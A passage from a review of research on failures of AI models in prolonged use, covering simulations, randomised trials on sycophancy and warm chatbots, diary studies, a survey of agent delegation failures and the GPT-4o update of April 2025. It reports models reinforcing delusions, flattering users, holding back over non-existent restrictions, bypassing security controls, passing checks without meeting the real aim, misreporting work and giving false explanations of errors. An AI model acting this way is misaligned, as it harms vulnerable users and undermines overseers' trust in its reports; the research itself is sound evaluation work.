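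The study is small, however. It used a single invented history, and each model gave one reply to each message at each length. The raters knew how much history each model had received, though not which model they were scoring. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticises the study for testing only five models and for using a conversation that adapted to GPT-5's replies instead of following a controlled script.

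*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Newer models wrote replies at successive points in 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

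A model may copy the bad replies already in the transcript, but that is probably not the whole explanation. After Moore and colleagues adjusted for how common the same behaviour was in the earlier replies, an extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

### Sixty days as a personal assistant

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can notice and resolve problems without being given a list of them. It has eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days and containing 24 problems. In one, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. The assistant has to connect the two records, consult both parties once it has permission, and complete the action the user approved by day 37.

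Six systems each went through every world three times. Five started a new conversation each day and carried forward saved notes, reminders and feedback. The sixth, GPT-6 Astra, ran in a separate setup, so its results are not strictly comparable. It resolved the most problems, 61.6%, and Grok 4.6 resolved the fewest, 23.6%.

The researchers classified 1,936 failures by main cause. In 30.2%, the assistant had not obtained, combined or retained the information it needed. In 21.3%, it failed to take an available action or adjust one that wasn't working. In 18.9%, it held back because of a restriction that didn't exist. In another 21.3%, the researchers couldn't determine the cause from the records. Forgetting is only part of the problem, since in about half of all failures the assistant had found the key facts before the deadline.

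In one case, a saved note kept a mistake going. On day 19, the Qwen assistant sent a request for a rent review, and the office rejected it because the evidence didn't match the procedure. The assistant guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to try again once it arrived. On day 24 it was still waiting, although the office had never asked for such a record. Each day's decision looks cautious and reasonable if you read only that day's conversation.

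Some of the problems might be hard to solve even in one day, so the success rates don't show that 60 days of history caused these failures. An additional experiment isolates the effect of a note. The researchers gave an earlier Qwen model a note that wrongly forbade it to contact someone. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials, and in 8 of 60 when they reworded the note without changing its meaning. When they corrected the note, the model made the inquiry in all 60. It never tried to make contact when that really was forbidden. The researchers wrote the false note themselves, so the experiment shows how much harm such a note can do but not how often models write one.

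### Could simulated users find these failures before release?

Most of these experiments needed no real users, which weakens the claim that red-teaming is bound to miss failures from prolonged use. A developer can write 60 days of events, or have one model play a lonely user while another replies, and look for the same failures before release. It can also repeat the test on every new version, which studies of real people are too slow to do. Mitchell and colleagues list simulated users as one of the main ways to gather long-term data, alongside randomised trials and field studies.

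Simulation is also cheap. Laban and colleagues estimate that their 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000, whereas Jain and colleagues paid each student $75 and waited two weeks.

Testers already use simulated users to study how models respond to delusions. In Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech published in 2025, a model plays a curious and suggestible user who drifts towards strange beliefs, and an AI judge scores the tested model's replies. According to Moore and colleagues, every model Paech tested reinforced delusions. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) are more detailed. Each has a type of delusion, a possible harm and a recent difficulty such as a breakup or job loss, all based on patterns in cases from 40 sources.

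This evidence shows that developers should run such tests, but not that the tests can replace real use. Simulated users differ from people in ways that affect the results, as the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment did. Laban and colleagues say that their simulated conversations don't represent real ones. They expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always supplies every necessary fact eventually and rarely wanders off the subject. But that user also supplies exactly one fact per message, which may be harder for a model to handle than the way most people write.

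Simulations of delusional users have also been too short. Nicholls and colleagues report that earlier ones typically lasted 8 to 20 turns, whereas real cases often involved hundreds or thousands of exchanges. They also doubt that a model can convincingly play someone in crisis for that long, so a researcher played Lee.

Replaying a real transcript avoids the need for an actor, but the user can't respond to the new model. If a safer model had questioned Lee's beliefs on turn 10, the other 106 turns might never have happened. A replay can therefore put a model in a situation it would not have reached by itself. It can also make a model look safer than it was in use. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the real transcripts again, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the originals, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some of that gap is expected,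 because the researchers chose the excerpts for their harmful replies. The rest may come from the original product's memory features and hidden instructions, which the replay lacked.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers almost always reach a model through a programming interface instead of the app that people use. The paper compares the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A developer could test through its own app more easily than outsiders can.

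Even a realistic simulation can't show how a real user changes, and testers have to know what to simulate. Nicholls and colleagues based Lee on published case reports and conversations with psychiatrists, and the characters in *Lost in Delusion* also come from cases. These tests can measure how a new model handles a known danger, but people had to come to harm before anyone wrote the script. Testers depend less on earlier victims when the model's answers can be checked. Laban and colleagues knew from conversation logs that people often leave out details, so they could measure the resulting errors without waiting for anyone to report one.

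## Randomised trials that follow users for weeks

To find out whether a model changes its users, researchers have to follow real people, and randomised trials give the clearest results. Researchers randomly assign each participant a version of a model, or no model at all, and compare the groups some weeks later. If the groups are large enough, they start out much the same on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference that is too big to be chance comes from the assignment.

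*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. In the updated analysis, none of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition.

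As with conversation logs, this link doesn't show that heavy use causes harm, because people may turn to a chatbot more when their lives get harder. Every group in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether participants as a whole would have been better off without one.

### Three weeks of flattery

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues called for trials of this kind in their 2025 paper on interaction harms, and Ibrahim has since led one. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Three groups each discussed personal problems with a different version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning. A fourth group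 used no chatbot. The suggested topics all involved something unwise the user had done or might do, such as neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there.

The researchers wiped the chat history after every session, so it couldn't make the model more sycophantic over time. Any trend across the three weeks had to come from the users.

People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family over the AI, but this preference was weaker in the sycophantic group. The gap between their inclination to ask people and to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

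Researchers often compare results from different scales using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. Here d was 0.19 for the advice gap and 0.20 for satisfaction, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect. If satisfaction scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

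Sycophancy made no significant difference to how much time participants spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, their intellectual humility, or how highly they rated themselves against the average person.

The satisfaction result also needs some caution because the measure was exploratory and the comparison is with the neutral model. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so it is unclear whether flattery lowered satisfaction or talking to a neutral model raised it.

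An average also doesn't show how an effect varies between people. If one participant in ten lost two points of satisfaction and the other nine lost none, the average would fall by 0.2 points, which is about what the trial found. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that averages can hide a harmed subgroup, but that searching for subgroups can also produce unreliable findings. Ibrahim and colleagues chose their subgroups in advance, and found that the main effects were no stronger among people who had weaker social networks, were more agreeable or trusted AI advice more.

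### Liking a model less and missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested models that behave as though they want a friendship. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activity at different strengths. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had life experiences, while the coldest was formal and distant. About 2,000 UK adults each talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

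In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. On average, they found the two about equally helpful.

Each Friday, participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People who used warm versions rated their sadness about six points higher on average. Sadness rose by about two points a week across all versions, slightly faster for the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less.

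That comparison may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and many people feel a little sad when an enjoyable routine ends. But people who used warm versions also expressed about six points more interest in AI companionship afterwards, which is harder to explain as sadness about the study ending.

Using a warm version for four weeks neither helped nor harmed people's emotional health compared with using a cold one. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence of no effect than most null results provide. Surprisingly, people assigned to discuss their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to debate government policy. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation,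 the people who debated policy had improved and the people who discussed feelings had not. The researchers therefore suspect a missed benefit more than direct harm, though people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

Half of the participants had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, but it mostly made no difference to how much they liked the model or how they felt after a month. Memory can make a model's replies more sycophantic, but there was little sign in this trial that it strengthened the model's effects on people. However, the conversations were short, and the model was much weaker than today's best models.

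### With a chatbot and without one

Most of these comparisons are between one chatbot and another. To learn what using a chatbot does in general, researchers need a group that doesn't use one.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group had a greater desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but the difference was gone by day 21. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

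This is decent evidence that Replika doesn't quickly hook the average person, but weak evidence that the app has no effect on loneliness, because only about 78 people per group finished. By a standard calculation, a trial that size has roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as those in the sycophancy trial.

In a Canadian trial, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot worked no better than the journal, and only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

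Trials can also take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services and detected messages people sent on their ChatGPT accounts from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

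Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This difference is about half the size of the effects of sycophancy. The p-value of 0.028 implies a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.19. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

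When Zhao and colleagues asked people in the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 42% reported little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. If AI use had been replacing this contact, that is a failure only in the broad sense, since ChatGPT's responses may have been fine.

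This result and the Replika trial, in which using a chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, can easily both be right. Ten minutes of chat a day displaces very little of someone's normal life, while people who give up every AI assistant have to find another way to do many small tasks. An effect of 0.10 would also have been too small for the Replika trial to detect reliably.

Zhao and colleagues found that the time people said they spent with AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell when they stopped using it. If heavy use were making people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. This suggests that the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial is partly a selection effect, with lonelier people choosing to use chatbots more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may misjudge their own use. People who had held their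 ChatGPT accounts for longer did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines, but account age wasn't randomised, so they may have differed from newer users in other ways.

### Immediate and cumulative effects

The trials found both immediate and cumulative effects. An immediate effect is present after the first conversation and may persist or fade with later ones. A cumulative effect grows over repeated conversations. An effect seen after weeks of use could be either kind, so it may not have taken weeks to develop.

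| Measure | Trial | Early in the trial | Over the following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging people find the model | Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions 11 points ahead | Lead fell to 4 points |
| Sadness that the week's chats are over | Kirk and colleagues | Higher with warm versions | Rose about 2 points a week |
| Seeing the model as a friend | Kirk and colleagues | Higher with warm versions | Little change |
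| Gap between asking people and asking AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | Smaller with sycophancy | Remained smaller |
| Feeling that the model understands | Ibrahim and colleagues | Higher with sycophancy | Rose, faster with sycophancy |
| Feeling that the model understands | Kirk and colleagues | Higher with warm versions | Fell about 2 points a week |

The results in the last two rows conflict. The sycophancy trial used a stronger model and fewer sessions a week, and the two teams asked somewhat different questions, but neither trial can show which of these differences matters.

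In the sycophancy trial, the shift towards asking AI for advice appeared early and lasted. In a separate experiment by the same team, people who had just finished one conversation with the sycophantic model expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). Much of flattery's effect on users may therefore be immediate. If so, a developer could find it before release by running single sessions with a few hundred people and asking them about their relationships as well as the model.

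Judging a warm model by a single session would overstate its lasting appeal and miss users' growing sadness at losing it. Developers often train models on preferences people express after one conversation, which Kirk and colleagues think may help explain why models have become so sociable. People also prefer flattery. When 500 people tried all three versions from the sycophancy trial, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them or was easy to talk to.

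Some effects may appear only after repeated use. People who talked to a warm version daily for four weeks became more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious, by about five points out of 100. In the separate group that had only one conversation, a warm version had no significant effect on this belief. But the researchers questioned that group a month after the conversation and the daily users right after their last one, so the single conversation may have had an effect that wore off. To separate the effect of repetition from that of recency, researchers would also need to question some daily users a month after their last conversation.

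The gap in daily social contact between Zhao and colleagues' two groups also widened during the fortnight, so the effect looks cumulative. A red team, or anyone else with only the transcripts, would not see it, because people in the fourteen-day group were mostly not talking to ChatGPT.

### Dropout, observation and ethics

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the comparison is no longer fair if different kinds of people then leave each group. In the sycophancy trial, 15.7% of people with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between conditions. Kirk and colleagues lost about 9% of the people who began their daily conversations.

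Dropout was more uneven when people gave up AI. About 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, who could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining while the others could earn only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were too busy seeing friends to fill in surveys, those who stayed would be lonelier on average than the full group. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured. By contrast, 19% of the people who finished in the fourteen-day group had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the effect look smaller.

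People may also behave differently because researchers are watching. Mitchell and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of controlled trials, along with the fact that only some kinds of people volunteer. Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end to ask for permission to collect the Replika conversations, so that people would chat more naturally. In the sycophancy trial, participants had to exchange at least seven messages with the model on a topic from a list. This is close to cooperative use, but someone with a real problem might have stopped after two messages or called a friend.

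Zhao and colleagues studied people's own habits, but participants knew when they were giving up ChatGPT. Those who expected a break from AI to make them more sociable may have reported that it did. The researchers had the comparison group abstain for one day partly to reduce this problem. The study also excluded people who valued AI too much to give it up for $40 a week.

None of the trials assigned people to a condition for more than four weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects of sycophancy would grow or level off over months. Longer studies lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year without random assignment, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants (37%) completed the second survey.

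Ethics limits the trials further, because researchers can't assign people to a model they expect to hurt them badly. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, gave participants educational material each week and explained the purpose of the research at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems. These safeguards are sensible, but they mean that the trial tested fairly mild behaviour in short daily sessions. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign anyone to a model that encourages delusions for hundreds of turns. Trials that take AI away from users avoid this problem, but they don't show which of a model's behaviours caused the effect.

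The trials are also far too small to study rare harms. If a month of use seriously harmed one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 users would have only about an 18% chance of including even one such person. Even then, the researchers would have a single case and could not tell from the group averages whether the model had caused it.

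## Diary studies, panels and surveys of users

A randomised trial can detect only the changes that researchers decide to measure. A trial about loneliness, for example, won't reveal that participants keep getting bad advice about their pensions. Diaries and interviews let people describe whatever went wrong in their own words, but these studies usually have small samples and rarely have a comparison group.

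### How a diary study works

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied people who used models such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in an online form within a few hours of each such conversation. Its 12 questions covered why they had turned to the model, what happened and how much they trusted it. They could also attach the transcript. Of the 32 people who started, 24 finished.

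This is an event-triggered diary, because a particular event prompts each entry. In a scheduled diary, people write at fixed times. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients write daily for four weeks about how they used language models while seeking medical care. Event-triggered entries record details while they are fresh. Scheduled entries rely more on memory, but they can also cover days when the person didn't use a model.

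Interviews usually follow. Volpato and colleagues spoke to each participant for 25 to 75 minutes. One researcher then labelled passages from the interviews and grouped the labels into themes, which the team revised several times. They found that people came to trust a model partly because its personalised replies felt familiar and partly because they felt in control of the conversation. The model's constant positive, personal language also seemed to make people more likely to forget they were talking to a machine.

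Diaries can record what the user wanted, what they did with the model's answer, and whether it later proved wrong. Logs usually lack this information. Suppose Marta asks which licence her café needs, and the model names the wrong one. The log contains her question and a confident answer. Her diary could add that she copied the answer straight into an application form, and that the council rejected the form eight days later.

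An event-triggered diary could easily miss the rejection, though. Marta would have written her entry within hours of the conversation, and a letter from the council doesn't trigger another entry. To find errors that surface days later, researchers have to ask about old answers again, either in later entries or in the final interview.

### Four days without a language model

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to stop using them for four consecutive working days. Such an interruption can reveal habits that are otherwise hard to notice. The ten people whose data they analysed were aged 22 to 36. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher.

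Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they recorded in an online diary what they would have typed, which service they would have used, what they were doing, how difficult the task was, how they felt, how stressed they were and how they would manage instead. They also answered longer questions at the end of each day and gave an interview of about an hour afterwards. Developers' logs could not contain this information, because participants never sent the prompts.

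Participants often underestimated how long their work would take, which suggests they hadn't realised how much the models were speeding it up. Some found that they had been handing over tasks central to their profession. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed his habit of copying code to and from a model without fully understanding it. All ten participants said using language models had held back their skills.

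They had also become reluctant to ask other people for help. One preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok for a second opinion. Two who did ask people during the study found them more helpful than a model. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others more.

These look like user-change failures, but Oh and colleagues didn't measure anybody's skills before or during the study, so the claim that skills had suffered is based on participants' own judgement. Discomfort alone is weak evidence of harm. One participant compared working without a model to living without a dishwasher, which suggests inconvenience more than harm. The researchers argue that the difficulties show how work has adapted to the technology and shouldn't be treated as individual shortcomings or lost skill.

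The study also selected people who already depended heavily on language models, so it can't show how common such dependence is. It may have missed some of the strongest cases, since one student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

### Twelve weeks of getting to know a chatbot

Most diary studies begin after participants have already formed their habits. To see how habits develop, researchers can recruit new users and question the same group repeatedly, which is called a panel study. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022), Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks as they got to know the companion app Replika.

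People formed relationships with Replika gradually, but they differed a good deal in when they began to confide in it and what happened afterwards. They tended to grow closer to it when it met a need for social contact or helped them reflect on themselves. Unpredictable events and technical difficulties could hinder or end a relationship. Replika has since changed, so these details may not apply to current companion apps.

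A doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), combines this study with two others. In one, 18 people with established Replika relationships looked back on how those relationships had developed. That group would have excluded anyone who gave up on the app early. Following new users revealed more varied paths and the drawbacks that shaped them, such as technical limitations.

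The third study repeatedly surveyed 28 new users, some of whom had also taken part in the interviews. It found that people could experience a seemingly trivial chat about their day as personal or intimate. An AI judge reading the log might well have labelled the same chat small talk.

Interviewing people once about their past use is quicker, but it depends on their memory and candour. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a researcher interviewed people for an hour each about how their trust in language models had changed. Some had lost trust and stopped using a model, while others kept adjusting which tasks they gave it.

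People's accounts of their own checking seem particularly unreliable. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that some survey participants said they verified a model's output completely, yet accepted its summaries uncritically. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is better evidence of how carefully people check, because it recorded what testers approved.

### Transcripts with the user's own verdict

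Self-reports are easier to interpret when researchers can also read the conversation. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that pairs the two. After a ChatGPT conversation, the user describes what they wanted and how it went, rates their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and provides a link to the transcript.

The researchers tested the extension for two weeks with 26 students recruited through course announcements at a university in the north-eastern United States. Participants entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards. They used ChatGPT as they normally would and reported conversations, good or bad, that they thought worth reflecting on. They sent 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194.

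Two researchers coded every conversation. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating suggested that ChatGPT hadn't met the student's goal. They found 45 failures (23% of conversations), even though average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5.

| Main problem | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misunderstood what the student wanted | 15 | 2.80 |
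| The student was dissatisfied, but the cause was unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| ChatGPT gave false information | 7 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT refused or lacked the ability | 1 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT didn't supply adequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |

Students rated conversations containing false information higher than those in which ChatGPT misunderstood them. Ojewale and colleagues suspect that the students noticed only some of the errors. If so, the count of seven is too low, because students couldn't write down errors they hadn't noticed.

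One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The transcript looked productive, but the student wrote in a note that ChatGPT "wasn't accurate about 10% of the time" and mentioned incorrect citations. Another student found that some section numbers came from an older edition of a text. Someone reading only the transcript would have needed to know which edition the student was using to notice the error.

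Cases like these show that a user's note can reveal a failure that looks like a success in the log. They don't show how often this happens, because the coders read the notes before the transcripts. To measure that, a separate group would have to label the transcripts without seeing the notes. An AI judge that checked every citation might also have caught some of these errors.

Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single message. This may be partly because models perform worse when instructions arrive over several turns, as Laban and colleagues found. A bad first answer also gives people a reason to write again, so failure may have caused some of the longer conversations. The students' reports can't show how much each effect contributed.

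### Failures that people recognise but don't recall

Agents can fail in ways that are harder for users to see, because users aren't involved in much of the work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "delegation failures", in which an agent does a job in a way the user didn't expect or want. Examples include changing files outside the agreed task or claiming to have done something it hadn't. The term doesn't include cases where the agent is just unable to solve a coding problem.

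The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding or AI agents, published between January 2025 and June 2026. They first built a list of categories by hand from 120 posts describing failures. A language model then searched increasingly large samples for missing categories, and a researcher reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23. The team stopped when a further search found nothing new.

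Reddit is useful for finding kinds of failure but unreliable for estimating how common they are, because people mostly post about what seems noteworthy. Mittal and colleagues therefore surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Before showing them any categories, they asked each person to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

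Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. At least one participant said yes for each category. The table compares some of these answers with each category's share of the failures that an AI classifier found on Reddit.

| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
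| Giving in to the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Unjustified confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check without achieving the real aim | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology when asked for an example, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced it. Across all 23 categories, neither the unaided examples nor the Reddit figures correlated meaningfully with what people recognised. A developer who ranks problems by number of complaints could therefore badly underestimate sycophancy.

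The scenarios may have made some people too ready to say yes by reminding them of something only vaguely similar, although participants called the failure implausible in 64 of the 365 answers. A bigger problem is that at most 17 people rated each category. Even if they had been a random sample of users, 15 out of 17 would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 64% to 99%. Participants also reported only whether a failure had ever happened, not how often.

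A low figure may also mean that users rarely notice the failure. Participants reported more experience of failures they considered easy to notice. They thought the most serious failures, such as bypassing a security control, were generally harder to notice. Some of the 12 people who said they had never experienced an agent bypassing a security control may simply not have noticed it.

#### What users did about it

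Participants also described how they had responded to each failure, or how they would. Among those who had experienced one, the most common longer-term response was to change the agent's instructions, which accounted for 36% of the measures they described. After an agent overstepped its authority, people tended to restrict its permissions. After it misreported its work or met a target without achieving the real aim, they more often checked the results themselves.

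One user discarded all of an agent's changes, redid the job by hand, and now reviews every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary. The user rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again, so a low severity rating can accompany a lot of extra work.

People who had experienced a failure generally considered it less serious than people who had only imagined it did, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned to deal with it, which would fit the coding logs, where experienced users gave agents more freedom but also interrupted them more. Alternatively, people who had bad experiences may have stopped using agents, and so never joined a survey of frequent users.

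### One user's catalogue of errors

An observant heavy user can describe an AI model's mistakes in more detail than a survey can. Chance Beyer used Claude Opus 4.6 for legal research and to organise evidence across several related lawsuits, and began naming the mistakes that recurred. After about 700 hours of work, Beyer looked for a guide to such errors, found none written for ordinary users, and decided to publish one. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) lists 22 patterns from more than 80 sessions over three months.

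Several of them look like accumulated-context failures. In "prior decay", Claude gradually stops following instructions from early in the work as the conversation grows. In "structural momentum", Claude keeps a document's structure after the content has changed enough to need a new one. Others require legal knowledge to spot, such as falling back on federal law when the user asked about Iowa law.

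In one incident, Claude saved a file in the wrong folder. When Beyer pointed this out, Claude argued that the folder was appropriate because the file was there and the save had worked. Without already knowing the correct folder, Beyer would have accepted this explanation. A red-teamer who isn't working on a real project has no correct folder in mind and might not notice the error.

A tester could give a model an instruction, add several weeks of simulated conversation and see whether the model still follows it. Beyer's claim that no single-session evaluation will ever catch patterns such as prior decay goes too far if it includes tests like this. Beyer's notes are valuable partly because testers can use them to choose which instructions to try.

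Beyer's explanations of what causes each error are much less reliable than the descriptions of the errors. Beyer attributes the patterns to training, model architecture and so on, but a user can't see any of these. Beyer also often asked Claude what kind of mistake it had made, and one of the essay's main claims is that models give convincing but false explanations of their own errors. Beyer calls this "retrospective coherence bias" and counts it among the 22 patterns, although it isn't in the published list.

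Beyer acknowledges most of the other limits. There was one observer, one field of work and no independent check of the labels. Beyer recorded errors, often several at once, only when they were disruptive enough to stop work, so small mistakes are under-represented. Beyer also predicted five ways in which one error would lead to another, but has not confirmed a case of any of them. Without a count of how often each pattern occurred, other users can't tell which to expect.

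### Rates, rare failures and the effect of writing things down

Even studies that count entries rarely give a usable failure rate, because the study's rules affect the count. Oh and colleagues required at least five entries a day. Ten people doing that for four days would produce 200 entries, exactly the number the researchers received. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often participants wanted to use a model.

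When people choose which conversations to report, the apparent failure rate can be even further from the true one. Suppose a student has 100 conversations and five of them fail. If the student reports all five failures and 15 successes, the apparent failure rate is 25%. If the student notices only one failure and reports it with 39 successes, the apparent rate is 2.5%. Ojewale and colleagues accept that their 23% describes only the conversations students chose to report. They suggest also collecting a random sample from people who agree to it.

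Diary studies are much smaller than the randomised trials, so they are even more likely to miss rare failures. If a failure does come up, the published results might still omit it. Volpato and colleagues, for instance, reported only themes that applied to at least a quarter of their participants. That threshold is reasonable for describing common experiences, but it would exclude a serious failure that happened to one person.

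Keeping a diary may also change how people use a model. Someone who has to write about trust after every conversation may think harder about whether to trust the answers. Cao and colleagues told all their patients at the start that language models were no replacement for professional care. This sensible precaution may have made the patients more careful. If a diary had asked Marta on day 30 whom else she had consulted, she might have rung her brother before handing in her notice.

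Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some people to keep a diary and others to answer questions only at the beginning and end. None of the diary studies described here had such a comparison group, so it is unclear how much keeping a diary changed their participants' trust and checking.

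## Case reports from prolonged use

A case report describes one failure in detail, usually drawing on transcripts, emails and interviews. A single well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and it can show the order in which things went wrong, which isn't visible in a trial's averages. It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody has counted the conversations that went well. It also rarely establishes the cause, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same person with a different model or none. Some case reports also cover what the developer knew at the time and why it did or didn't act, which participants in a diary study or trial can't know.

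### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who described extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. They felt it understood them better than any person did. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

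Meanwhile, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In training for such an update, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

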